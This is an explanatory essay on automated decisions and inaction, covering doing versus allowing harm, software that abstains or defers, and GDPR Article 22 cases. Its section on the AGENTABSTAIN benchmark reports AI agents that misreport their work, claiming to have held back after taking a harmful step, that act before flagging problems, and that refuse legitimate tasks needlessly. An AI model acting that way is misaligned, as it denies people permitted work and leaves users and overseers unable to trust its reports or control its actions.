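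The argument that declining to decide is itself a decision fits a benefits backlog well. If 5,000 people have no money because nobody has opened their files, the government helped cause this by requiring an official to approve each claim before payment and by deciding how many officials to employ. The backlog is therefore a choice, at least if the government knew about it and could have afforded more staff. But nobody may have chosen to put a particular claimant's file at the bottom of the pile, so the argument is much weaker when applied to individual cases than to policies.

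Treating inaction as a decision doesn't imply that acting is always better. A government that builds a motorway can predict that some workers will die, and it may still be right to build it. Sunstein and Vermeule regard an acquittal as an action too, but they think requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt can be defended on the ground that convicting the innocent does more harm than acquitting the guilty. An agency could similarly treat a wrongful refusal as worse than a wrongful payment because it does more harm, without calling one an act and the other an omission.

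### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers would answer that this argument is directed against the wrong distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, think doing harm is no worse than allowing it, while almost all their opponents disagree. The law professor Youngjae Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* (2011), concedes that governments can't avoid acting, but points out that the difference between doing and allowing harm isn't the same as that between action and inaction. The philosopher Philippa Foot distinguishes doing from allowing by whether the agent started the sequence of events that led to the harm or allowed it to continue.

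A lifeguard who walks away from a drowning swimmer allows him to die, although walking away is an action. If an agency's computer cancels a woman's benefit whenever nobody confirms her address, the agency does something to her even though no official acts. In the same way, Robodebt's managers continued to do harm when they left the system running after lawyers had questioned it.

The distinction between killing and letting die still applies to people who work for the state. An ambulance driver may not run over one person to reach five others in time. Lee also gives the example of the United States repealing its federal speed limits in 1995. A later study attributed 12,545 deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. Because Sunstein and Vermeule deny that the distinction applies to governments, they seem committed to saying that the government killed those people. It is more natural to say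 that the government allowed more people to die on the roads, and then to ask whether that was justified. *Killing in Good Conscience* raises the related worry that the same reasoning would justify other state injustices as well as executions.

But Lee doesn't think the distinction between doing and allowing is enough to excuse a government. He imagines a prison guard who offers to free five children if a prisoner named Sophie shoots another prisoner. Perhaps she must refuse if the children are strangers, but this is much less clear if they are her own, because she has a duty to protect them. The distinction matters most between strangers, and a government isn't a stranger to its citizens. A duty to protect still has limits, since a father may not kill someone to get organs for his five dying children. Lee concludes that governments have duties to protect people and to limit their own use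 of force, and that these duties can conflict.

Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, offers a better guide to blame. Her example, which Lee quotes, is a mother whose boyfriend murders her child. The mother had a duty to protect the child, so she can't defend herself by saying that she did nothing. But how guilty she is depends on her state of mind. In increasing order of guilt, she might have overlooked a danger she should have noticed, ignored one she knew about, been practically certain that the child would die, or wanted the child dead.

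Lee objects that ranking wrongs in this way doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Burning a Picasso on purpose is worse than losing one through carelessness, but you can accept that and still not know whether to burn one to save nineteen others. Lee is right, but Steiker's ranking still helps in judging officials who fail to decide. One official forgets a file, another knows that people are losing their homes because of the backlog and does nothing, and a third delays deliberately, hoping that claimants will give up. The claimants go unpaid in each case, but only the third official is clearly as much to blame as someone who wrongly refuses them.

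### Official silence

Delay can be worse for an applicant than refusal because she may have nothing to appeal against. One legal remedy is the *deemed refusal*. If an agency hasn't answered an application by a deadline, the law treats the application as refused, and the applicant can appeal. A legislature can also treat silence as approval, which gives the agency a strong reason to answer on time. In either case, the legislature sets the default outcome instead of leaving it to the agency.

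A deemed refusal counts as a decision even though nobody made it, so it doesn't involve the mental process that the majority of the Australian court required in Mr Pintarich's case about the tax letter. The law can therefore address the effect of silence on people without treating it as an official's choice or fault. The remedy is incomplete, though, because a deemed refusal comes with no reasons, and the applicant has to appeal without knowing what was wrong with her claim. Automation could also make a deadline almost worthless, because an agency could always meet it by programming its computer to refuse every unfinished claim on the last day.

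Sunstein and Vermeule note that American courts also often review an agency's failure to act, but that lawyers disagree about whether inaction has some special immunity from review, an issue the Supreme Court considered in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). They think the reason for any such immunity is mostly practical, because judges can supervise only so much of what agencies do. They give a similar explanation for why the government is generally not liable under the US Constitution for failing to protect someone from private violence. If they are right, a court that declines to review an agency's inaction hasn't found that the agency behaved well. The law on government inaction therefore supports the claim that not deciding has consequences much more than it supports any general view about blame.

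### A car that keeps its lane

We may forgive a person who freezes in an emergency because she had no time to think. *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018), a post from the American think tank New America, argues that this excuse doesn't apply to a self-driving car. A human driver who swerves into another car may have panicked, but the self-driving car's response was fixed in advance, whether its developers wrote a rule or trained the car on data. The post likens the car's swerve to premeditated injury. That goes too far, since the developers were planning how to divide a risk that someone would have to bear, without intending to hurt anyone.

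The post gives the ordinary example of a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other. It could stay in the exact centre of its lane, move away from the truck and towards the small car, or move away from the small car because the people in it are more vulnerable. All three are defensible. Staying in the centre leaves the small car less room than the developers could have given it, even though it looks like doing nothing. The developers had months to think about this, so they should be able to explain their choice.

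A car that stays in its lane and hits someone standing there does harm, because the car itself hits them. If a runaway truck is about to hit that person instead, and the car could block the truck but stays in its lane, the car only allows the harm. The distinction between doing and allowing harm can therefore still apply to a program, but it doesn't depend on whether the program was instructed to do nothing.

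Benefits software involves similar but less dramatic choices. Suppose a claim is missing a doctor's letter. The program could refuse the claim, hold it and tell the claimant what is missing, or pay her for a month while she finds the letter. A programmer who chooses to hold the claim has decided that everyone in this position will go without money for now. The programmer can't plead overwork, as an official who puts one such file aside might.

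Sometimes, however, nobody chose what the program does in a particular kind of case. The programmer may never have thought about failed uploads, and the software may then refuse the claim because its general rule counts a missing letter as a lack of evidence. A learned model will also give some answer in situations that nobody imagined. These outcomes have consequences, but at most someone chose to release the software without finding out what it would do.

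The claim about blame holds in a limited form. If the people responsible considered the case, they have to justify an instruction to do nothing just as they would any other instruction. They may be able to, since it may be best to hold a claim for two days while the claimant sends a letter. If they didn't consider the case, they are to blame only if they should have.

### A supervisor who lets a refusal stand

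Suppose a supervisor on the loop looks at an automated refusal and lets it go out. She can stop refusals, but they don't need her approval. Baum and Laux argue that she makes no causal difference to this refusal, because it would have gone out anyway. But they think her watching still has a point, because by letting the refusal through she certifies it, and she would have stopped it if it had been faulty.

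People who say a supervisor made no difference by letting an automated refusal stand are comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had been watching. A claimant who complains about the supervisor knows the refusal would have gone out in that case too, but she is comparing it with what would have happened if the supervisor had stepped in. On that comparison, letting the refusal stand made a decisive difference to her, because the supervisor could have stopped it.

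The more errors the supervisor would catch, the stronger the evidence her silence provides that a refusal is correct. Suppose the software issues 10,000 refusals and 500 of them are wrong. For simplicity, assume that she never stops a correct one.

| Share of wrong refusals she stops | Refusals she lets through | Wrong refusals among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 500 (5.0%) |
| 10% | 9,950 | 450 (4.5%) |
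| 90% | 9,550 | 50 (0.5%) |

A refusal that the careful supervisor lets stand is only about a tenth as likely to be wrong as an unchecked one, while the careless supervisor's review barely lowers the chance of error. The agency could tell claimants in both cases that an official had reviewed the decision, and its records might look the same, since a supervisor who doesn't intervene may leave no trace of whether she was paying attention. An agency that wants to rely on her silence should plant some refusals it knows are wrong among her cases and count how many she stops.

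Whether the refusal is still an automated decision depends on what the reviewer did. If she read the file and concluded that the refusal was correct, a human judged the case, even though the software produced the result and would have issued it without her. The refusal is still fully automated if she only watched a list scroll past, because nobody judged the case.

A supervisor who sees that a refusal is wrong and lets it through has made a decision. She is about as much to blame as if she had refused the claim herself, because her job is to protect claimants from such errors and she could have stopped this one with a click. But if she has to watch 600 refusals in an eight-hour day, she has 48 seconds for each. If she misses an error at that speed, the effect on the claimant is the same, but she didn't choose to let it through, and most of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace.

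### Flint's lead pipes

An institution can also decline to use software at all, which leaves the decisions to whoever or whatever already makes them. A benefits agency that rejects a new system keeps its existing officials, with their delays and errors. People sometimes call refusing to automate the cautious course, but the proper comparison is between the officials' errors and the ones the software would make.

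Flint made this kind of choice when it gave in to residents and dropped its model for finding defective water pipes. Huq notes that afterwards crews found pipes that needed replacing in a far smaller share of the homes they inspected.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the crews can dig at 1,000 homes in a season. If they use the model to choose the homes and its hit rate is 60%, they find 600 defective pipes. If people choose the homes and the hit rate is 20%, they find 200. The city pays for the same number of digs either way, but 400 more households keep their defective pipes that season when people choose. If the crews eventually reach every home, those households only wait longer. If the money runs out first, they may keep the pipes for good.

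Although a dig that finds a sound pipe lowers the hit rate, it shows the household that its pipe is safe. Residents may reasonably value that, since they may not be willing to rely on a model's prediction, especially if they have little trust in the city. The lower hit rate was a serious drawback of going back to human choices, but it doesn't prove that residents gained nothing.

Flint had a working model and chose to stop using it, and that choice had consequences. A city that had never tried a model might not have known what it was missing. Flint may be less to blame than if it had damaged the pipes itself, since it allowed a harm from pipes already in the ground to continue, but this is a weak excuse for a city with a duty to protect the people who drink its water. How much blame it deserves depends on whether officials knew that the hit rate would fall so far, and on whether they could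 have met the residents' concerns in some other way.

A software company could use the same argument to sell its product, telling an agency that every month without it harms thousands of people and that refusing to buy is as bad as causing the harm. The agency should first ask for evidence that the product works better than its own staff. Sunstein and Vermeule's conclusion about executions depended on studies of deterrence that Steiker called highly suspect. Waiting can also be the right choice when a system is untested, provided the agency uses the time to run a trial and the existing process isn't doing great harm.

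The agency should also ask whether buying the product and keeping everything as it is are its only options. Sunstein and Vermeule's example allowed only two packages, but an agency can usually hire more staff, simplify its rules or automate part of the work. In James's terms, its choice isn't forced. A city like Flint could use the model to choose 800 of the 1,000 homes and keep 200 digs for residents who ask for one. With the same invented hit rates, the crews would find 480 defective pipes at the 800 homes and 40 at the other 200. The total of 520 is 80 fewer than with the model alone but 320 more than without it.

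## What happens to the cases a system declines to decide?

A city that lets a model choose 800 of its 1,000 digs divides the work before anyone looks at a particular house. Software can also divide the work case by case. A benefits agency's program might pay the claims that look clearly valid and leave the doubtful ones undecided. An *abstention* is an output indicating that the system will not decide a case. An abstention that passes the case to another decision-maker, usually a person, is a *deferral*.

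Deferral lets officials concentrate on the doubtful claims. Whether it works depends on how well the software picks those claims, how well the officials decide them, and what happens to claimants while they wait.

### When to decline

A model that classifies claims usually gives each possible answer a probability. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs *d*. If the most likely answer has probability *p*, choosing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Declining is cheaper when d < 1 − p, which is the same as

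p < 1 − d.

This is Chow's rule, named after Chi-Keung Chow, who published an influential paper on it in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 0.2 for declining and 1 for an error, so the system should answer only if its probability of being correct is above 0.8. It should answer at 0.88 just as it would at 0.96. With two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a system should never decline if the penalty for declining is more than half the penalty for an error.

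Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to its answers on a group of claims but gets only 75% of them right. With d = 0.2, the system will answer them all at an average loss of 0.25, more than the 0.2 it would lose by declining. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer.

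Two figures describe the performance of a system that can decline cases. *Coverage* is the share of cases it decides, and the *error on accepted cases* is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Suppose a model's predictions are correct for 99% of 6,000 claims, 95% of another 2,000, 85% of another 1,000 and 60% of the last 1,000, and that the probabilities it assigns match these rates.

| Claims the system declines | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Error on accepted claims |
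|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 710 | 7.1% |
| The 1,000 least certain | 90% | 310 | 3.4% |
| The 2,000 least certain | 80% | 160 | 2.0% |
| The 4,000 least certain | 60% | 60 | 1.0% |

Declining the first 1,000 claims prevents 400 errors, while declining the last 2,000 prevents only 100. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that Chow found such diminishing returns to be a general feature of the trade-off.

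A company selling this software could truthfully advertise an error rate of 1%, but only if the software left 4,000 claims for somebody else to decide. If the software decided every claim, it would make 710 errors. Deferring the 1,000 hardest claims to officials reduces the total to 610 if officials get 30% of them wrong, but raises it to 760 if they get 45% wrong.

### Who receives the case

Chow's rule takes the loss from declining a case as given. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that also model the person who will receive the case. The system compares the expected loss from its own answer with the expected loss from that person's answer, including the time they spend on it.

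Declining cases when the model's confidence is low can give different results from declining them when a person would do better. Suppose a model is right about 70% of claims involving a rare illness, and officials are right about 60% of them. A system that declines whenever its confidence is below 80% would send these claims to the officials, who make more errors. For claims with a missing payslip, the model might be right 90% of the time, and an official who can phone the employer 99% of the time. The same system would keep those claims, although a short phone call would prevent most of the errors.

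To learn this, the system needs past claims for which the agency knows both what officials decided and what they should have decided. Selective labels make such records scarce. Officials also differ from one another, as the American bail judges did, so a system that models the average official may send a case to someone much worse than average. And most past records come from officials who worked without the software, who may decide differently once they know it has declined to decide a case.

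### The price of a delay

An agency can easily underestimate the cost of declining to decide a case, because its budget covers the reviewer's salary but not the claimant's overdue rent. Suppose the software correctly estimates a probability of 0.85 that a claim is valid. Paying an invalid claim costs 1,000, while refusing a valid one does 4,000 worth of harm, since the claimant may lose her home. An official could review the claim without error for 50 in staff time, but the wait would do 900 worth of harm to a valid claimant.

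| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | 0.15 × 1,000 | 150 |
| Refuse now | 0.85 × 4,000 | 3,400 |
| Send for review | 50 + 0.85 × 900 | 815 |

The agency should pay for the delay. If it ignored the delay, review would appear to cost only 50 and would wrongly look like the best choice. Even a perfect review is worthwhile here only if the wait costs a valid claimant less than about 118.

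The same mistake affects many other claims. For a claim that is valid with probability *p*, review is cheaper than payment if

50 + 900p < 1,000(1 − p),

which is true when *p* is below 0.5. Without the 900, review seems cheaper whenever *p* is below 0.95. An agency that ignores delay will therefore hold up every claim with a probability between 0.5 and 0.95, and most of those claimants are entitled to their money.

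The agency could also change the default outcome by paying the claimant while an official reviews her claim. Suppose it loses 200 on each invalid claim before the review ends. Review then costs 50 + 0.15 × 200 = 80, compared with 150 for paying without review, and a valid claimant loses nothing by waiting. Whether the software should decline to decide a claim therefore depends on what the agency does with the claim next.

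The cost of declining can also differ between claimants. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule that allows for this. An agency could set a high cost for a new applicant with no income and a low one for somebody whose payments continue during the review. But someone has to choose these numbers, and setting the harm of a wrongful refusal at 4,000 instead of 1,000 is partly a moral judgement.

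### Clinicians and a model that defers

Researchers often estimate the benefits of deferral by simulation. They collect decisions that people and software made separately, then calculate what would have happened if people had handled the cases the software declined. This assumes that people decide a declined case just as they would if there were no software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states. *Selective prediction* means withholding predictions that seem likely to mislead and asking the person to decide alone.

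The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem that can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. Each cause has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions about each patient. Each clinician assessed nine of the study's 45 patients.

All the clinicians judged three patients without AI. For the other six patients, 125 clinicians saw all of a model's predictions. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of any prediction the researchers had marked as harmful. Before starting, this group had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The researchers marked 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and those 28 were right only about a tenth of the time. The following results cover the decisions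 related to those 28 predictions.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Gave a treatment the patient didn't need | Withheld a treatment the patient needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to both overtreat and undertreat patients, as one would expect from automation bias. Withholding those predictions removed nearly all of the extra overtreatment, but undertreatment stayed as high as when clinicians saw them. It was 11 percentage points higher than among clinicians without AI, a statistically significant difference. In acute respiratory failure, undertreatment may be the more dangerous error.

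Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it wasn't one. The conditions with visible predictions may also have come to mind more easily. Undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may have helped, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small for a firm comparison.

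The evidence of harm is weaker for diagnosis, the study's preregistered main outcome. Clinicians diagnosed 63% of the conditions correctly without AI, 53% with the wrong predictions and 62% when the model deferred. They missed more conditions after a deferral than without AI, 46% against 39%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also gave deferral an advantage that no hospital could, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A working system has to rely on its own confidence, so it would show some wrong predictions and hide some useful ones. The study therefore tests how people respond to deferral but reveals little about how well software can choose when to defer. The clinicians were also filling in an online survey, with no patient in front of them.

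Still, the result suggests a risk for any agency that automates part of a decision. If a program fills in two boxes on a disability assessment and leaves the third blank, the official may read the blank as a "no". The agency would have to test its officials while they use the software, because they may not be as accurate with it as they are without it.

### Groups with little data

Abstention can also treat groups unfairly. Suppose a lender has records of many borrowers with long credit histories but of few recent immigrants. In each group, 78 of every 100 applicants would repay. For every 100 applicants with long histories, the model gives 80 a 95% chance of repaying and 20 a 10% chance. It can't tell the recent immigrants apart, so it gives each of them a 78% chance.

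If the system declines to decide whenever its confidence is below 85%, it decides every application from the first group immediately, because it is 95% confident of repayment in 80 cases and 90% confident of default in the other 20. It sends all the newcomers to a loan officer, so the 78 who would have repaid have to wait, although nobody programmed the system to treat newcomers differently.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse this problem in lending and sentencing. They measure a model's uncertainty by its entropy,

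H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives both answers a probability of 0.5. The newcomers' 78% corresponds to an entropy of 0.76, while the other applicants' predictions have entropies of 0.29 and 0.47. With two possible answers, declining above a fixed entropy amounts to declining below a fixed confidence.

Sargeant and colleagues argue that in lending, people from groups with sparse or unreliable records wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Two people who are equally likely to repay may go through different procedures because the lender has less data on one person's group. Withholding an uncertain prediction also discards information that might help the officer.

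In sentencing, the groups with sparse data may include women and ethnic minorities. If a model that estimates the risk of reoffending abstains more often for them, judges will more often sentence them without its help. It is less clear that this disadvantages them. A judge sentences every defendant anyway, so abstention need not add any delay, and a defendant who values a human decision might prefer the model to abstain. Sargeant and colleagues accept that the effect depends on how well judges decide unaided.

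Their two examples use imaginary models, so they don't show how large the disparities are in practice, but the paper cites studies that found uncertain predictions concentrated in under-represented groups. The cause of the uncertainty matters, because a lender can sometimes correct a badly calibrated model, whereas thin credit histories may leave it truly uncertain. A model can also be confidently wrong about a group, and abstention doesn't help the people it misjudges in that way. Sargeant and colleagues cite research which found that COMPAS, the American risk tool, too often classified women as high-risk.

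One proposed alternative is *selective friction*, in which the official always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. Every applicant then goes through the same procedure. But if the system predicts that an applicant will repay and flags that prediction, the official may still refuse her, out of prejudice or because the flag looks like a bad sign. If most flags fall on one group, that group will also receive most of these refusals.

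Sargeant and colleagues consider friction legally safer than abstention but leave open whether it leads to better decisions. Their evidence on how lenders override predictions is weaker than they suggest, because it comes from a study of bail judges. The clinicians' results also give some reason for caution about friction, since those who saw the wrong predictions did worse than those who got the deferral message, though nobody tested whether a yellow flag would have helped them. A lender that keeps using abstention could reduce the harm by hiring enough loan officers to answer newcomers as quickly as everyone else.

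### Agents that should have stopped

A model that scores claims can decline to decide one when its probability falls below a threshold. An AI agent that handles a claim from start to finish may find only halfway through that two records conflict or that a tool it needs has failed. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop in such situations. It ran 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces, such as booking travel, managing files and sending money.

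The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail. The agent should have completed one task and either refused the other or asked a question about it, for example because an instruction was ambiguous. An agent that always acted or always refused would not have got both tasks right in any pair. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, did so in just under 60% of pairs.

On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and properly declined 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. In 19.7% of the runs where an agent should have declined, it went ahead without any sign of a problem. In another 2.6%, it took the harmful step and then claimed to have held back. In 17.8%, it took no harmful step but didn't tell the user that it had declined.

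Needless refusal is harder to measure, because an agent that fails at a legitimate task may have bungled it rather than refused it. Liu and colleagues reported needless refusals separately for three models. They also tested whether the models did better with strict instructions to check everything first and to refuse or ask if any check failed.

| Model and instructions | Declined a task it should have done | Failed to decline properly | Got both tasks right |
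|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 5.4% | 56.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, strict | 11.5% | 24.9% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, usual | 7.6% | 57.0% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, strict | 9.5% | 33.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, usual | 18.8% | 21.0% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict | 40.7% | 7.1% | 51.2% |

The strict instructions greatly improved the two models that had been too ready to act, but they made Claude Opus 4.7 decline two in five of the tasks it should have done, and its overall score fell. Whether an agency should accept that depends on how the harm from needless refusals compares with the harm from wrongful actions, as in Chow's rule. Strict instructions may be justified if a needless refusal only means that an official has to answer a quick question, but not if a claimant has to wait three weeks.

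Many of the agents' failures happened even though they had the relevant information. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign. Agents were also no better at declining tasks that involved changing something than tasks that only asked for a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

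None of these simulations decided a real person's claim. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But skill at completing tasks didn't reliably come with restraint. Gemini 3 Flash completed more of the legitimate tasks than any other model and was among the worst at declining the rest. A deployer shouldn't assume that a more capable agent will be better at stopping.

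If an agent stops without alerting anyone, no official has a reason to open the claim, and a new applicant goes unpaid. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian for a separate checkpoint that blocks an agent's next step when the agent lacks information, verification or authority. The checkpoint asks for clarification, runs a limited check or hands the case to someone else. The agency would still have to employ someone with enough time to decide the referred cases before applicants' rent is due.

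## What does the law require when no person decides?

Whether an agency must have a person decide such cases depends partly on where it operates. Some laws forbid automated decisions, with listed exceptions. Others allow them if the deployer provides certain protections, or require a person to confirm the result. Still others let people opt out, or only require the deployer to disclose that it uses software. A refused claimant might therefore be entitled to a human decision in one country but to little more than a brief notice in a privacy policy in another.

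### A ban with exceptions

The best-known rule is Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's welfare benefits has a legal effect. Refusing someone a loan may not, but the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision the right covers.

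A deployer may still make such a decision in any of these situations:

- The deployer needs the decision to enter into or carry out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and includes suitable protections.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the protections to legislators, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that those protections must include the same three rights. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, the deployer also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

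A European government could use software alone to refuse a disability claim if its parliament had passed a suitable law. The claimant could ask for a person to review the refusal, but only after it had taken effect. This right of appeal doesn't put a human in the loop, so Article 22 of the GDPR often gives people less protection than its opening words suggest.

The wording also left unclear whether the rule applied only if someone objected. The Court held in the same judgment that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. This matters because people who don't know that software decided their case can't object to it.

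In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article as part of its digital omnibus package. The new text would allow deployers to make solely automated decisions only in the three listed situations. It would also let them rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal had apparently not become law by 4 November 2026, when *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), from the British law firm Mills & Reeve, still described the original right as current EU law.

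### When a score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers decided whom to lend to.

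If SCHUFA had been right, OQ would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated. The lender, which made the decision, didn't know, and SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision. The Court pointed out this gap and closed it by reading the word "decision" broadly. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

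Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how lenders use it in practice. A score that lenders treat as one factor among several does not count. If a loan officer is free to ignore a score but almost never does, the applicant is in much the same position as if the officer had to follow it. The Court's reading makes more sense as a way of assigning duties than as ordinary usage, in which calling a score a decision is odd, because it places those duties on the company that can fulfil them.

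The Court set no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on a score before Article 22 applies. Suppose one bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, and another refuses 600. The ruling plainly covers the first bank's use of the score. Staff at the second bank seem to weigh other factors too, but the score could still have decided many of the 600 refusals. A scoring company might therefore have to obey Article 22 when it sells a score to the first bank but not when it sells the same score to the second.

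The judgment didn't ban credit scoring. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for that exception. The court had serious doubts about the exception because the national law regulated how lenders use scores but not how companies produce them.

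### What the person is entitled to know

People subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian case tested what that means. A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that CK was not creditworthy enough.

Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the judgment on BAILII, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good, so it didn't explain why the company had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company hadn't told her enough, or at least hadn't adequately explained why it couldn't. When she tried to enforce the ruling, Vienna's city authorities decided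 that the company had already complied, although it had told her nothing more.

A second Austrian court asked an expert what CK would need. He listed the data about her that the company had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted the company to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

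*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice, summarises the Court's ruling of February 2025. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that it could help to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

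Such a comparison can help an applicant apply again, but it could also mislead her. When a model has many inputs, many small changes would usually reverse a refusal, and the company can choose to disclose the least embarrassing one. It could tell her that living longer at her address would have helped, but not that a different postcode would have helped too. The Court's demand for the principles "actually applied" is therefore more important than its suggestion about comparisons.

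A company that wants to protect a trade secret or other people's data now has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Member states can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian law had done. This is a sensible compromise, because CK couldn't have discovered the contradiction in Dun & Bradstreet's account without some idea of the real calculation, and an official can check the formula without publishing it. But this depends on the official having the time and skill to check, and CK was still in court years after a final judgment in her favour.

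### The fine against Uber

The largest penalty so far for breaking Article 22 followed a 2020 complaint to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed it on behalf of more than 170 French Uber drivers. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch Data Protection Authority took over the investigation under the GDPR's system for cross-border cases. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring their data outside the EU.

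On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a third fine, of €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which concern incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and closed accounts permanently when the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions.

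Uber disputes part of this account. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the system suspected fraud when, for example, a driver seemed to take needless detours or accept trips without meaning to finish them. Uber said that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed accounts permanently without human review. The authority concluded that software had sometimes permanently closed the accounts of drivers with low ratings without such review. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports Uber's statement that it ended the automated fraud suspensions in 2021 and the rating-based deactivations in 2022. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

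The disagreement about permanent closures matters to the appeal because a real human review would take those closures outside Article 22. It matters less for temporary suspensions. A driver who loses a week's work may be unable to pay his rent, even if a person later restores his account. Uber's defence that such suspensions were usually brief is relevant to how serious they were, but it doesn't show that anyone reviewed them first.

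Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the suspensions for suspected fraud and the other years. But the authority based the amount on Uber's turnover, and this makes it hard to judge the fine by the harm to drivers. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, compares it with Uber's turnover of about €44.5 billion in 2025. The legal maximum is 4% of worldwide turnover, so

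0.04 × €44.5 billion = €1.78 billion,

and the fine is about 46% of that, or 1.85% of turnover. A fine calculated this way is meant to hurt a large company enough to change its behaviour, but it doesn't compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation.

Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own that have major consequences", and that a human should have looked at these decisions first. Article 22 is less strict. If one of its exceptions had applied, Uber could have let the software decide first and given drivers access to a person afterwards.

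Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board wrote on 8 October 2026 that there was no final court decision yet. Reuters notes that European courts often reduce or overturn large fines after years of appeals. The fine shows how the regulator reads Article 22, but the courts may disagree with its findings or the amount.

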